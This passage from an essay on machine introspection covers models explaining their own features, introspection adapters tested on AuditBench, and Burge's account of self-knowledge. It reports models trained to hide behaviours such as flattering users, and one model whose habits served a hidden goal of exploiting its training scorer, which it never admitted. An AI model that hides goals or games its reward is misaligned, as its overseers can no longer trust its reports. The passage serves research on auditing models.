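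Models explained themselves better than a different model explained them. Qwen3 8B predicted the exact effect of such swaps on itself 64.0% of the time, while a Llama model with the same training predicted the effect on Qwen 54.1% of the time. Without training, Qwen was right 5.0% of the time. In a third task, the models predicted how Qwen's answer to a multiple-choice question would change if a hint were removed from the prompt. Qwen was right 83.4% of the time, and Llama 58.1%.

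Part of the advantage again comes from resemblance between models. Llama 3 8B described the features of Llama 3.1 8B about as well as that model described its own, while a Llama model with 70 billion parameters did worse. Singh and colleagues argue that a model has this advantage because its computations already use its own form of representation, whereas another model must first learn to translate it. If so, the advantage would be real but would not be introspection.

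These explanations are designed to be separate from what they describe. For example, the model can give "city names" as a description of what activates a vector without thinking about Tokyo. Li and colleagues also point out that training changes the model doing the explaining but not the model being explained. Strictly speaking, the trained model describes an earlier version of itself.

In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) separated the ability to report a behaviour from the behaviour itself even more clearly. They trained one adapter across hundreds of models, each with a known behaviour, to make each model describe its own behaviour. They then attached the adapter to the 56 models of AuditBench, a test set in which each model has learned to hide a behaviour such as flattering users. With the adapter attached, 50 of the 56 models gave at least some correct descriptions.

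The model has the behaviour before the adapter is attached and keeps it after the adapter is removed, so a model can have a disposition without being able to report it. Even with the adapter, its descriptions can leave out what matters most. Another model, from outside this set, had learned dozens of habits that served a single hidden goal of exploiting flaws in the system that scored its answers in training. With the adapter attached, it reported 16 of 52 habits but never stated the goal.

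### Sharing a source without containment

The best results in Atkinson's experiments suggest that a model's choices and reports usually agree because they share a source, although neither is part of the other and one can fail without the other. The same adapter weights influence both, which makes it less likely that the model reports by an unrelated route. But the weights produce one set of activations when the model chooses and another when it reports, and the two can differ.

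The model chooses in one conversation and reports in another, so the choice can't be part of the report. For the report, the model is asked how heavily it weighted each feature "while making your decision", but it is also told not to state a decision, and it may not have made one. If it hasn't, the report can be accurate only as a description of how it generally chooses.

Such a statement is about a standing disposition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Introspection* (2010) describes introspection as a way of learning about current or very recent mental states. Burge's guarantee is even narrower, because it covers only a thought that someone has in the act of ascribing it to herself. A person who says she generally prefers quiet hotels can be wrong without being a counterexample to Burge.

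A model can also write that it gives noise a weight of 60 without weighing noise at all, whereas Oscar has to think the thought he reports. At the early checkpoint, the preferences guided the model's choices, but the model described them wrongly. Its later reports were accurate because training had changed the network. Oscar needs no such change to be right about what he is thinking.

To get closer to Burge's case, an experimenter would have to ask about a single choice while the state behind it was still available. She could let the model choose a hotel and, during the choice only, slightly strengthen the activations that represent the weight on noise. The change would have to be too small to alter the choice, or the model could infer the extra weight from its own answer. She would then ask how much noise had mattered. The report would come from the standing preference if the model gave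 its usual weight. If it gave a higher one, the report would draw on the state involved in that choice, though the state might have caused the report without being part of it.
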